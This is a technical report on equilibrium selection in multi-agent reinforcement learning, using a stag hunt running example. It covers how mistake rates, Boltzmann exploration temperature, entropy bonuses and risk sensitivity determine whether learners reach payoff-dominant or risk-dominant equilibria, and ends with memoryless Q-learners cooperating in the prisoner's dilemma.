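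So an agent that explores more when its rewards are low might favour stag, while one that explores more when its two actions look similar favours hare. Exploration can also decline with experience. Bergin and Lipman cite work by Lawrence Blume in which the mistake rate in a state falls quickly as players visit it more. Many long-run outcomes are again possible, because players rarely experiment in states they visited often early on and may never leave them.

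Local interaction limits how much varying mistake rates can change the outcome. Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi, in *Contagion and State Dependent Mutations*, show that when players interact only with neighbours, any given pattern of mistake rates still selects the risk-dominant equilibrium once the population is large enough. Ellison's circle of 101 players suggests why. One mistake can move the circle from stag to hare, but moving it back takes at least 50. Even if stag hunters made mistakes at a rate of ε^10 instead of ε, one such mistake would still be more likely than 50 ordinary ones.

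Ille, in *State-Dependent Stochastic Stability and the Non-Existence of Conventions*, lets both sample sizes and mistake rates vary with the possible loss. The usual equilibrium is still selected if the payoffs have a certain symmetry, or if only the relative size of the loss matters.

### Boltzmann choices and the potential function

For log-linear (or logit) learning, the Boltzmann rule in which players move one at a time, there is a simple way to calculate the long-run outcome. Some games have a potential function, which gives each outcome a number. Whenever one player changes action, the number changes by exactly as much as that player's reward. For the running example, one such function is:

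| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 1 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 0 | 1.5 |

The gaps in the table are what a player loses by being the only one to switch, which is 1 at the stag equilibrium and 1.5 at the hare equilibrium. At temperature τ, the long-run share of time spent in each outcome is proportional to e^(potential/τ). At a temperature of 1, both players hunt hare 49% of the time, both hunt stag 30% of the time, and they fail to coordinate the rest of the time. As the temperature falls, the pair spends nearly all its time in the outcome with the highest potential, which here is hare.

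The potential is highest at hare even though the rewards are highest at stag, because the potential depends only on what each player gains or loses by changing its own action. When all the agents receive the same reward, that reward is itself a potential function, so both are highest at the same outcome. The same learning rule would therefore select stag if each hunter received the sum of both hunters' rewards, which is 6 when both hunt stag, 3 when both hunt hare and 2 when they hunt different animals.

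In an example from Zhang and colleagues, two players with shared rewards dig for treasure at one of two sites. One site yields 1 near the surface and 0.5 deeper down, while the other yields nothing at first and then 2. With log-linear learning, the players came to choose the second site nearly all the time.

### Copying whatever did well in the last round

Players who copy successful actions can reach stag if luck has a large enough effect on which actions they copy. *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching* (Robson and Vega-Redondo, 1996) changes how players meet in the model of Mailath and colleagues. Each player meets one random partner per round instead of playing everyone else, so an action's average reward depends partly on luck. Players then move towards the action with the higher average reward in that round. In symmetric two-action coordination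 games, this process selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium as mistakes become rare, and reaches it relatively quickly.

Miękisz outlines the proof in *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players*. With the running example's payoffs, suppose 100 players all hunt hare and earn 1.5 each. Then two of them hunt stag by mistake and happen to be matched with each other, so they earn 3 each. Stag now has the higher average payoff. If everyone revises at once, they all copy it, so two mistakes and a chance match are enough to move the whole population from hare to stag.

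Leaving stag takes far more mistakes than leaving hare. Hare hunters never earn more than 2, while stag hunters who meet each other earn 3. Even if every hare hunter meets a stag hunter, stag hunters average at least 2 until more than a quarter of the population hunts hare, which takes 26 mistakes. With a mistake rate of one in 1,000, the population would leave hare after about 20,000 rounds but would practically never leave stag.

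The players who copy the lucky pair misread the evidence, since anyone who had switched to stag alone would have earned nothing. But because they all switch together, stag becomes the right choice. If they played many rounds before revising their choices, the average payoffs would reflect what each action usually earns, and play would settle on hare again.

Miękisz shows that the number of players can have the same effect. If only one player revises at a time, then for any small fixed mistake rate, a large enough population mostly hunts hare. A very small population also favours hare. With the running payoffs, this happens with fewer than four players, which means two, since Miękisz assumes an even number. When one of them hunts hare by mistake, that player earns 2 and the other earns 0, so the other copies hare.

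Here too, more accurate estimates can lead to the worse equilibrium. The result is most relevant to training methods that copy successful agents, because an independent learner does not observe other agents' payoffs.

### Learners that seek or avoid risk

A learner can also favour stag because it likes gambles. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, replace the average reward in the learning rule with the entropic risk measure. The value of an uncertain reward X is

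(1/β) × ln E[e^(βX)],

where E means the average over possible partners. For small β, this is roughly the average plus β/2 times the variance. A positive β therefore makes uncertain rewards more attractive, a negative β makes them less attractive, and β = 0 gives the ordinary average. One random agent revises at a time, with either uniform mistakes or Boltzmann choices.

Risk-sensitive agents have a different threshold for hunting stag. In the notation of the four payoffs, they prefer it when the share of stag hunters is above

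(e^(βP) − e^(βS)) / [(e^(βR) − e^(βT)) + (e^(βP) − e^(βS))].

With uniform mistakes, a large population selects stag when this threshold is below one half and hare when it is above. For the running example, the formula gives:

| β | Share of stag hunters needed | Selected in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 90% | Hare |
| 0 | 60% | Hare |
| 0.23 | 50% | Changes here |
| 0.5 | 39% | Stag |
| 1 | 22% | Stag |

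Mohammadi and colleagues prove that there is exactly one such switching point whenever the payoff-dominant equilibrium differs from the maximin equilibrium, in which each player takes the action with the best worst case. In the running example the maximin equilibrium is hare, which always yields at least 1.5, while stag can yield 0. A large enough population selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium above the switching point and the maximin one below it. Boltzmann choices give the same pattern, but with a different switching point, about 0.35 here. These values depend on the units of reward, so multiplying all the payoffs by ten would divide the switching points by ten. If one equilibrium has both the higher payoff and the better worst case, agents select it whatever their attitude to risk.

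The paper extends part of this to games with more actions. In a four-action example, one equilibrium gives each player 10, but its action can also yield −10. Another gives each player only 5, but its action never yields less than 2. The theory guarantees that a large population selects the first if β is above 0.231 and the second if β is below −0.347. These limits are conservative. The upper limit is ln 2 divided by the gap between the equilibrium's reward and the highest reward any other action could earn. In the running example that gap is 3 − 2 = 1, so this formula gives a limit of 0.69, about three times the exact switching point.

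Risk-seeking also affects which equilibrium agents move toward early in learning. When agents start by choosing at random, their partners hunt stag half the time. Ordinary learners favor stag only if their partners hunt it more than 60% of the time, but at β = 0.5 the threshold is 39%, so risk-seeking agents tend to move to stag without needing a rare run of mistakes.

Mohammadi and colleagues simulated a short-run case with two populations of 100 agents that preferred different equilibria. Each population started evenly split between the two actions, and the agents made 1,500 individual revisions in total. As the first population became more risk-seeking, more of the 250 runs at each setting ended at the equilibrium it preferred, which was not necessarily better for both populations.

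Risk-seeking also lowers an agent's reward when its partner keeps hunting mostly hare. At β = 1, an agent will hunt stag with a partner who does so only a quarter of the time, earning 0.75 on average instead of the 1.625 it would earn by hunting hare.

### A rule that compares the equilibria

None of these rules makes an agent compare its payoffs at the two equilibria. In 2012, Jason Marden, Peyton Young and Lucy Pao proposed a rule that effectively does. Zhang and colleagues use it as one of the interchangeable rules in their framework for games with many situations.

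Under this rule, each agent is either content or discontent, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. A content agent usually repeats its last action, but experiments with a tiny probability ε^c, where c is at least the number of agents. A discontent agent picks an action at random. A content agent stays content if it finds that nobody has changed action. In all other cases, an agent becomes content with probability ε^(1 − r), where r is its latest reward, so it is much more likely to become content after a high reward than after a low one.

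Dividing the running example's rewards by 3 makes the reward 1 for hunting stag together and 0.5 for hunting hare together. Let ε be 0.01 and c be 2. From either equilibrium, one experiment is usually enough to make both agents discontent, after which they try actions at random. If they both try stag, they are certain to become content. If they both try hare, each becomes content with probability 0.1, so both do with probability 0.01. The long-run odds are therefore about 100 to 1 in favour of stag. The size of the rewards directly affects which equilibrium is selected, which it never does under best replies.

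Zhang and colleagues extend the rule to longer games by working backwards from the last step, where the value of an action is its reward and the rule behaves as in a one-step game. Once behaviour there has settled, the values in the previous step settle too, and so on back to the start. They tested this on a two-step stag hunt in which both players must choose stag twice to get 3.75 each, while hunting hare together gives them 1 each. In 100 runs of 10,000 updates, log-linear learning moved towards hare and the contentment rule towards stag.

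They also prove general versions of both results. Log-linear learning selects the policy with the highest potential in games that have a suitable potential function. The contentment rule selects the policy with the highest total reward, whether or not it is an equilibrium. A related rule by Bary Pradelski and Young selects the equilibrium with the highest total reward, if the game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

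The contentment rule and Pradelski and Young's rule require interdependence in every situation and at every step, meaning that no group of agents can be cut off from the influence of the rest. Each agent must also observe the others' actions and store a value for every combination of all the agents' actions. With ten agents and two actions each, that is 1,024 values per situation instead of two.

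Slow convergence may be the bigger problem. Zhang and colleagues leave the speed of convergence as an open question, and they say the sample efficiency is not ideal in the version that learns entirely from experience. The contentment rule becomes very slow with many agents, because the probability of an experiment shrinks as their number grows. With ten agents and ε = 0.01, a content agent would experiment at most once in 10^20 rounds.

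### Cleverer players

Young's players reply to past behaviour as if it will continue. A cleverer player might recognise that the partner is also adapting and reply to the partner's predicted next move instead. *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model* (Sáez-Martí and Weibull, 1999) added such players to a model in which two sides divide a surplus. Cleverness helped in some cases. But if everyone was equally well informed about past play, the long-run outcome was still the one Young had found, the Nash bargaining solution (the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains).

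Matros extended this to all finite two-player games. As long as some players are not clever, the clever players do not change which minimal curb set is selected. A curb set is a group of actions that players have no reason to leave if they expect everyone to stay within it. In the stag hunt, each of the two equilibria is a minimal curb set. If the selected set contains several actions, the share of clever players can still affect how often players use each one.

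Even in the stag hunt, players can fail to coordinate forever if all of them are clever. Suppose all players in one role have been hunting stag and all players in the other have been hunting hare. Clever players in each role expect their partners to react to this history by switching, so they keep hunting the same animal. An ordinary player breaks the deadlock by replying to what the other side has been doing.

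Khan and Peeters (2014) allowed players to reason any finite number of steps ahead. In *Deep and shallow thinking in the long run*, Nax and Newton (2021) summarise this work as showing that cleverness changes the outcome only when clever players on one side have small samples, which lead them to predict a change that won't happen.

In the running example, suppose everyone hunts stag and ordinary players sample nine past moves. A clever player predicts what the partner will do by sampling three of the moves the partner will react to, all made by players in the clever player's own role. If two of the three are accidental hare hunts, the clever player expects the partner to switch to hare and switches first. If several clever players do this in a row, the partners see enough hare to switch as well. Because the clever players predict badly from too little evidence, two mistakes can now overturn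 either equilibrium, and hare is no longer favored.

Nax and Newton study a different model, in which players see what everyone is currently doing and make Boltzmann choices. Level-1 players expect others to keep their current actions. Level-2 players expect others to behave like level-1 players, and so on. Nax and Newton prove that if a game has a risk-dominant equilibrium in a suitably general sense, the players select it in the long run whatever their levels are, even if the levels differ between players or change over time. (Players who choose entirely at random are an exception, since their presence can make several outcomes stable.)

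Extra levels of reasoning don't help in the stag hunt. Suppose 65% of a large population hunts stag. A level-1 player expects that share to continue and prefers stag by 0.125, while a level-2 player expects everyone to switch to stag and prefers it by 1. At 55%, both prefer hare, by 0.125 and 1.5 respectively. The threshold is 60% for both, but the level-2 player has a stronger preference on either side of it. If players revise one at a time, a level-2 population has to give up twice as much reward as a level-1 population to leave either equilibrium. The difference between the amounts for the two equilibria also doubles, so level-2 reasoning strengthens the long-run preference for hare and makes the population take longer to leave stag.

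No matter how many steps ahead these players reason, they predict their partner's next move and reply to it without treating it as a result of their own earlier moves.

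## How the exploration rate removes the better equilibrium in Q-learning

The theory of rare mistakes describes learners that hardly ever explore. Agents in training explore much more than that, and enough steady exploration eliminates the stag equilibrium rather than just shortening their stays there.

### The smooth Q-learning equation

Suppose each agent keeps a value estimate for each action and chooses by the Boltzmann rule with temperature τ. It plays many rounds with fixed probabilities, moves its estimates towards the average rewards, and then recalculates the probabilities. If the steps are small, the probability x_i of taking action i changes smoothly:

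dx_i/dt = x_i [ (r_i − r̄) − τ (ln x_i − Σ x_j ln x_j) ]

Here r_i is the average reward of action i against the partner's current behaviour, and r̄ is the agent's average reward over all its actions. The first term makes an action more likely if its average reward is above r̄. The second term makes common actions less likely and rare ones more likely, so by itself it would lead to equal probabilities. The temperature sets the weight of the second term.

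For a stag hunter in the running example, the equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x) [ 2.5y − 1.5 − τ ln(x/(1 − x)) ],

where x and y are the probabilities that the agent and its partner hunt stag. If both are at 90%, stag pays 0.75 more than hare. The pull towards randomness is 2.2τ, which is 0.44 at a temperature of 0.2 and 0.88 at 0.4. The agent therefore hunts stag more often at the lower temperature and less often at the higher one, although stag is the better action in both cases.

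The second term also makes the agent forget. In *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) track the logarithm of the odds between two actions, which grows with the current difference in their values and decays at a rate set by exploration. An early advantage would count forever without exploration, but this decay makes it fade, so an agent keeps a strong preference only while the preferred action still has the higher value.

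Kianercy and Galstyan (2012) point out in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* that the equation assumes the agent updates all its estimates equally often, which an ordinary Q-learner does not do. Scaling up the updates of rare actions corrects this. The equation also omits randomness, so a pair of agents at a stable resting point never leaves it by chance.

A resting point is a pair of strategies at which neither agent's probabilities change. Setting the bracket to zero gives

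x_i = e^(r_i/τ) / Σ e^(r_j/τ).

At a resting point, each agent makes a Boltzmann choice based on the rewards that the other's Boltzmann choice produces. Economists call this a quantal response equilibrium, a concept Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove, 2021) shows that every game has at least one at any positive temperature. These resting points approach Nash equilibria as the temperature falls to zero, and uniformly random play as it rises without limit.

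### The critical temperature

Kianercy and Galstyan worked out the resting points for all games with two players and two actions. With any positive exploration, the agents cannot cycle forever and must end at a resting point. In a coordination game with little exploration there are three, one near each Nash equilibrium, and the middle one is unstable. Above a critical exploration rate, only one survives, and it is the one belonging to the risk-dominant equilibrium. (The exception is a game in which neither equilibrium is risk-dominant.)

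If both agents in the running example have the same temperature, they hunt stag equally often at every resting point, and that share x solves

ln(x/(1 − x)) = (2.5x − 1.5)/τ.

The solutions are:

| Temperature | Stag resting point | Unstable middle point | Hare resting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99.9% stag | 62% | under 0.001% stag |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 65% | 0.06% |
| 0.3 | 95% | 70% | 0.7% |
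| 0.35 | 88% | 77% | 1.5% |
| 0.4 | none | none | 2.7% |
| 1 | none | none | 35% |

As the temperature rises, the stag point and the middle point move towards each other, and they meet when the two sides of the equation have equal values and equal slopes. Equal slopes require τ = 2.5x(1 − x). Together the two conditions give a temperature of about 0.363 and a stag share of about 82%. Slightly above that temperature, both points disappear, the agents' stag share falls from 82% to about 2%, and their average reward falls from 2.37 to 1.48.

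Stag hunting collapses at 82%, even though stag is the better reply whenever the partner hunts it more than 60% of the time. Boltzmann agents keep hunting stag at a given rate only if its payoff advantage is large enough to sustain that rate, and at 82% the advantage is only 0.56. If both agents become slightly more random, the advantage shrinks, which makes them more random still. At the critical temperature, this feedback continues until the agents settle on hare.

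Epsilon-greedy agents have no such feedback, because their rate of random moves is fixed. If they knew the exact values, a pair hunting stag would keep doing so until ε reached 0.8, when each would be hunting hare 40% of the time. A Boltzmann pair collapses at a level of randomness that corresponds to an ε of only 0.35. (In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the speed at which epsilon-greedy agents revise their policies matters too, as Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, show.)

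### Why cooling does not bring stag back

Suppose the agents explore at a temperature of 0.4 until they settle, and the temperature then falls back to 0.2. Both equilibria exist again, but the agents now hunt stag only 2.7% of the time, and they would need to be above the middle point, at 65%, to return to the better equilibrium. Their rate of stag hunting instead falls to 0.06%, although they hunted stag almost all the time at the same temperature before the exploration.

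Raising the temperature further doesn't help the agents reach the better equilibrium. At very high temperatures they hunt stag nearly half the time, but never more than half, and the middle point is never below 60%. They therefore start below the middle point, however slowly or quickly the temperature then falls.

A short burst of exploration can be harmless, though. If the temperature returns to 0.2 while both agents still hunt stag more than 65% of the time, they recover. The outcome depends on how long the exploration lasts as well as how intense it is.

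Exploration can also remove the worse equilibrium, as it does in Kianercy and Galstyan's own example, a stag hunt in which two stag hunters get 6 each, two hare hunters get 2 each, a lone hare hunter gets 3 and a lone stag hunter gets 0. Stag is risk-dominant because it is the better reply whenever the partner hunts stag more than 40% of the time. The equation for this game's resting points is the mirror image of the one above, with the temperature doubled. Above a temperature of about 0.73, the hare equilibrium disappears, and agents stuck at hare move to stag and stay there when the temperature is lowered again.

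The one-shot prisoner's dilemma has no critical temperature because it has only one resting point. Cooperation decreases as the temperature falls. With Skyrms's payoffs, agents cooperate 27% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 6% of the time at 0.363.

### Two schedules, and exploration by one agent

Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, tested what happens when the exploration rate changes during training. One of their stag hunts has exactly the payoffs of the running example. They used two schedules:

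- Explore-then-exploit starts with high exploration and reduces it steadily to zero.
- The cyclical schedule starts with low exploration, raises it to a peak around the middle of training, and then lowers it to zero.

Under both schedules, and all combinations of the two, the agents ended up hunting hare regardless of where they started. The cyclical runs show the loss of the stag equilibrium most clearly, because a pair can start out hunting stag successfully, explore for a while, and end up hunting hare once exploration has stopped.

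Their theorem explains why the change is permanent. In the stag hunt, the resting points plotted against the two agents' exploration rates form a surface with two separate pieces. If an agent hunts stag more than half the time at a resting point, stag must give it a higher payoff than hare, so its partner must hunt stag more than 60% of the time. By the same reasoning, the first agent must also be above 60%. At every resting point, then, either both agents are above 60% or both are at 50% or below. Once the agents leave the upper piece, no path of resting points leads back to it.

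Exploration by one agent can be enough to move both from stag to hare. Suppose the partner doesn't explore and always takes the better action. While the partner hunts stag, stag pays the exploring agent 1 more than hare, so it hunts stag with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/τ)). This probability drops to 60% at a temperature of about 2.47, nearly seven times the critical temperature for two exploring agents. Above that temperature, the partner does better with hare and switches. The exploring agent then hunts stag about 35% of the time, and as its temperature falls, it settles on hare too. At very high temperatures, the exploring agent picks each action about half the time, like the partner assumed in the definition of risk dominance.

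Exploration can reduce payoffs by an arbitrarily large amount. Leonardos and Piliouras construct a game in which two stag hunters get 2M each, a lone hare hunter gets 2M − 1, two hare hunters get 2 each, and a lone stag hunter gets 0, where M can be any large number. Pairs that begin near stag and explore little end with 2M each, while pairs that explore enough end with 2 each. With M = 100, each agent's payoff falls from 200 to 2. The critical temperature for equally exploring agents is about 0.32 whatever M is, because a stag hunter who switches alone always loses just 1.

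The result reverses if a lone stag hunter gets 1.5 instead of 0. Stag then becomes risk-dominant, and exploration leads pairs to stag when they would otherwise have stayed at hare with 2 each. Exploration can multiply or divide the final reward by any factor, depending on which equilibrium is risk-dominant.

### Battle of the Sexes

The prediction is less definite when the agents earn more at different equilibria. In Leonardos and Piliouras's version of the Battle of the Sexes, two agents choose between options A and B and get nothing unless they match. If both choose A, the first agent gets 1.5 and the second gets 1. If both choose B, the first gets 1 and the second gets 2. The equilibrium at B is risk-dominant because the product of the agents' losses from deviating alone is 2 there, compared with 1.5 at A.

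In the stag hunt, both agents would choose hare against a partner who picks each action with equal probability, but in this game the first agent would choose A and the second B. The surface of resting points here has a middle region that links the two ends, so exploration can lead to either equilibrium. Leonardos and Piliouras kept the first agent's exploration schedule fixed, changed the second agent's, and got different outcomes.

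The payoffs show that when only one agent explores heavily, both end up at the equilibrium its partner prefers. If only the first agent explores heavily, it acts almost randomly, the second settles on B, and the first follows as its exploration rate falls. If only the second explores heavily, the first settles on A and the second follows. When both start out nearly random, the one that stops exploring first has the advantage.

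Leonardos and Piliouras describe the dividing line as whether the agents' interests are aligned, but their theorem depends on whether both agents would make the same choice against an opponent who chooses by coin flip. If the second agent's reward for hunting hare alone in the running stag hunt is reduced from 2 to 1, both agents still prefer the stag equilibrium, and hare is still risk-dominant by the product rule. But the second agent would now choose stag against the coin-flipping opponent, so the surface is connected and the outcome again depends on when each agent explores.

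### More actions and more players

Leonardos and Piliouras also ran games with ten actions per agent, in which the potential function took values up to 10. With intense cyclical exploration, all 100 starting points led to the outcome with the highest potential. When one agent explored less, all of them, including those close to the best outcome, led to a single outcome with a potential of 9.56. Exploration removed the influence of the starting point in both cases, but it did not reliably select the best outcome.

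Chan, de Keijzer and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games*, calculate how much exploration it takes to remove that influence in games with many actions and randomly drawn payoffs. After rescaling the temperature for the number of actions, they find that the critical rate for a large number of players, p, is roughly

(1 + c) √(e(p − 1)),

where c is the correlation between two players' payoffs and e is about 2.718. Players with identical payoffs therefore need about twice as much exploration as players in a zero-sum game. In simulations with two, three and five players, the theory matched the results fairly well but tended to overestimate the critical rate, especially when payoffs were nearly uncorrelated.

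They also predict that, as the number of actions grows, a small share of actions, usually less than 1%, becomes vanishingly rare even above the critical rate. In practice the agents stop trying these actions, although formally they still explore all of them.

Chan and colleagues suggest the critical rate as a reasonable choice because it keeps a bad start from leading learners to a bad equilibrium. This helps only if the remaining equilibrium is good. They leave the best exploration rate as an open question, but the stag hunt shows that it isn't always the rate that guarantees a unique outcome.

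### Entropy bonuses in deep learning

Deep policy-gradient methods usually encourage exploration with an entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that rewards the agent for keeping its choices random. In a one-shot game this is equivalent to Boltzmann exploration. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) state in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that the Boltzmann choice maximises expected reward plus the temperature times the entropy. The entropy coefficient, which sets the size of the bonus, corresponds to the temperature.

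*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) proves that a similar threshold exists for teams that share one reward in games with many steps and hidden information. Above some finite entropy coefficient, exact policy-gradient learning with a table of probabilities leads to the same joint policy from every starting point. This holds for the usual entropy bonus, which rewards randomness at the current step, but can fail for methods that also reward randomness later in the game. In one of the paper's examples, such an objective keeps two incompatible optima however large the coefficient is.

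In a small game, two partners each choose one of three actions. They get 2 if both choose the first or both choose the second, −2 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and 1 if either chooses the third. When the bonus has a low coefficient, each training run settles on the first or second action. Somewhere between coefficients of 1.0 and 1.2, the runs start to reach the same result, and the third action becomes the most likely. Against a partner who chooses uniformly at random, the third action earns 1 and the others average 1/3, so this is the same preference for safety as in the stag hunt.

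The safe equilibrium is worse for partners who trained together, who get 1 instead of 2, but better for partners who trained separately. Agents from different runs that had learned the first or second action would match only half the time and average 0.

Forkel and colleagues found the same benefit in larger games with PPO, a policy-gradient method. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, agents trained with a coefficient of 0.05 played almost as well with partners from other runs as with their own. In the cooking game Overcooked, play with partners from other runs could keep improving up to a coefficient of 0.5, whereas the earlier work they cite had gone no higher than 0.1. After training, they removed the randomness by having each agent always take its most likely action, which often recovered the reward lost because of the bonus. But in a third game, Yokai, a coefficient high enough to make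 all runs agree produced very poor play even after this step. In the stag hunt used as this report's running example, the same step would turn agents that hunt stag 35% of the time into agents that always hunt hare.

Geng and colleagues describe a case in which exploration helps cooperation. Two agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 5. Any defection ruins the environment, and both agents then earn nothing until it recovers, which has a 5% chance each round. With a discount factor of 0.9, both cooperation and defection can be stable. About half of the starting points lead to cooperation at an exploration strength of 0.5, and all of them do at 1.5. At higher strengths the agents still lean towards cooperation, but they act too randomly to sustain much of it.

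This follows the same rule as the stag hunt result, though the outcome is the opposite. If both agents cooperate half the time, cooperating is worth about 0.1 more than defecting because it helps keep the environment intact. This makes cooperation the better choice with a random partner, so exploration removes the defecting equilibrium instead of the cooperative one.

Some recent methods deliberately use entropy to select an equilibrium. *DICE* (2026), a method for coordinating language models, uses it to reduce many possible joint conventions to one. *Phi-Actor-Critic* (2026) starts training with a high entropy target and steadily lowers it, much like explore-then-exploit, because agents can't estimate their regret for actions they have never tried. It also adds terms meant to steer agents towards efficient outcomes. Plain Q-learners have no such terms, and in the running stag hunt example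 the schedule alone would lead them to the hare equilibrium.

### Reward scale and accuracy

The resting points depend only on reward divided by temperature, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on them as dividing the temperature by ten. Multiplying the payoffs in the running example by ten, to 30, 20, 15 and 0, raises the critical temperature from 0.363 to 3.63. At a temperature of 1, a pair of learners has only the hare equilibrium with the original payoffs, but with the larger ones it also has the stag equilibrium and can stay there.

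Two experiments with the same entropy coefficient may explore to very different degrees if their rewards are on different scales, and rescaling rewards to make training more stable can change which equilibria exist. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect, because only the differences between actions matter. In comparisons of large and small models, an apparent effect of size could come from a difference in reward scale.

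More accurate value estimates can also have the same effect as lowering the temperature. If the errors in an agent's estimates are independent at each choice and follow a Gumbel distribution, always taking the action with the highest estimated value is exactly Boltzmann exploration, and smaller errors mean a lower temperature.

Lowering the effective temperature from 0.4 to 0.2 lets a pair already hunting stag stay there, where before it would have drifted to hare. A pair already at hare chooses stag 0.06% of the time instead of 2.7%. A pair that starts undecided, at 50%, goes to hare at either temperature. Accuracy helps agents keep the equilibrium they have reached, but it doesn't lead them to the better one.

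Deliberate exploration can remove the stag equilibrium even when agents estimate rewards accurately. The smooth equation already gives each agent the exact average reward of every action, so estimation error can't explain why agents lose the equilibrium at the critical temperature of 0.363. A more accurate learner with the same entropy bonus has less accidental noise, but the bonus alone is enough to end stag hunting above that temperature.

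## Exploration, learning rate and memory in the prisoner's dilemma

In a stag hunt, exploration can lead learners away from the better equilibrium. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium because defecting always gives a higher payoff, yet simple Q-learners often cooperate. Economists care because competing firms face a similar problem. Both earn more if both keep prices high, but each gains by undercutting the other. When pricing programs learn to keep prices high without any agreement between their owners, economists call it algorithmic collusion. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2025) cites evidence from German petrol stations, where pricing software raised profit margins only when several competitors used it.

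### Cooperation without memory

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, study two epsilon-greedy Q-learners that each have $2 at the start of every round. Each can keep the money or put it into a shared pool, which is multiplied by a factor g between 1 and 2 and split equally. With g = 1.8, both players end up with $3.60 if they both contribute and $2 if they both keep their money. If only one contributes, that player ends up with $1.80 and the other with $3.80. Keeping the money therefore earns a player $0.20 more whatever the other player does.

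The learners store nothing about earlier rounds except their two value estimates. In simulations with an exploration rate of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.05, they learned to defect when g was low. When g was high, they mostly cooperated, in irregular cycles. While both cooperate, each occasionally tries defecting and earns $3.80, so its estimate for defecting slowly rises. Once that estimate exceeds the one for cooperating, the learner starts to defect, and its partner soon does too. Both now earn about $2 a round, and because they defect almost every time, their estimates for defecting fall quickly. Their estimates for cooperating hardly change because they rarely cooperate. Cooperating soon has the higher estimate again, and both return to it.

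Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The learners explore independently, but each one's reward depends on both actions, so their estimates rise and fall together. In effect, each learner compares what it earns when both cooperate ($3.60) with what it earns when both defect ($2), and never gets a good estimate of what it would earn by changing its action alone.

This cooperation isn't an equilibrium of the one-shot game, because either learner would earn $0.20 more per round by defecting against the partner's current behaviour. Defecting would backfire in the long run because the partner would learn to defect too, but neither learner takes that into account. The partner's defection wouldn't be a punishment, since learners without memory can't punish.

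To analyse the cycles, Banchio and Mantegazza let the learning steps become very small and assume that both learners start with the same estimates. Cooperation can then last only if the exploration rate is below

1 − √((2 − g)/g),

which is 0.67 for g = 1.8 and 0.18 for g = 1.2. Above that rate, every starting point leads to defection. Below it, some starting points lead to defection and others to lasting, imperfect cooperation. With an exploration rate of 0.1, their formula implies that learners of the second kind prefer cooperating 99% of the time at g = 1.8 and 86% of the time at g = 1.2.

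The cycles stop when learners have better information. Banchio and Mantegazza show that learners learn to defect if they update their estimates for all actions at the same speed, including actions they didn't take. Here too, both learners do worse when they are more accurate.

### Why it ends, and why that can take so long

Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, prove that this kind of cooperation eventually ends under epsilon-greedy exploration. Their theorem covers the prisoner's dilemma and several forms of price competition and auction. Without exploration, a pair of learners can cooperate forever because neither tries anything else. When exploration is rare, a series of single random moves can take the pair from cooperation to defection, but leaving defection requires two random moves at once. The resistance method, which counts the random moves needed to get from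 one state to another, therefore shows that only mutual defection is stochastically stable.

This is compatible with the lasting cycles because the two analyses take different limits. Banchio and Mantegazza keep exploration steady and shrink the learning steps until chance no longer affects the outcome. Xu and Zhao keep the learning steps fixed and make exploration rare, so a chance sequence of moves will eventually break any pattern of cooperation.

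The wait can be extremely long for patient learners, because exploration makes them overestimate bad actions. Take a prisoner's dilemma with T = 1, R = 0.8, P = 0.1 and S = 0, and a discount factor of 0.9. Two learners that have cooperated for a long time value cooperation at 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 8. If both happen to defect in the same round, each gets only 0.1. But Q-learning adds the discounted value of the best action afterwards, so the estimate for defecting moves towards 0.1 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.3, although constant mutual defection is worth only 1. When the pair later starts to defect repeatedly, this estimate falls, and both may go back to cooperating long before it reaches 1. Further exploration can then raise it again.

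In simulations of price competition, Xu and Zhao found that the time needed to reach the competitive price grew faster than exponentially with the discount factor. As they lowered the learning rate at a discount factor of 0.75, the time needed rose, fell sharply, then rose again. When they stopped even one of the two learners from exploring unprofitable prices, the pair became competitive within a reasonable time.

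In *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, Dolgopolov (2024) derives a closed-form relationship between the learning rate and the payoffs that determines whether memoryless learners end up cooperating or defecting as they stop experimenting. According to Xu and Zhao, these learners ignore future rewards, and mutual cooperation can be stochastically stable if they explore by the Boltzmann rule.

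The simplest case has a learning rate of 1, so that each estimate equals the last reward from that action. Two cooperators then value cooperating at R and defecting at P, which is what defecting paid when they gave it up. One of them has to try defecting to end the cooperation, and this looks worse by R − P. Two defectors value defecting at P and cooperating at S. Both have to try cooperating in the same round to escape, at a combined apparent loss of 2(P − S). As the temperature falls, the pair therefore spends nearly all its time cooperating if

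R − P > 2(P − S),

and nearly all its time defecting if the inequality is reversed. With the payoffs 1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0, the two sides are 0.7 and 0.2, so cooperation lasts. With Skyrms's payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, they are 1 and 2, so defection lasts. An epsilon-greedy pair ends up defecting in both games, because only the number of random moves matters to it.

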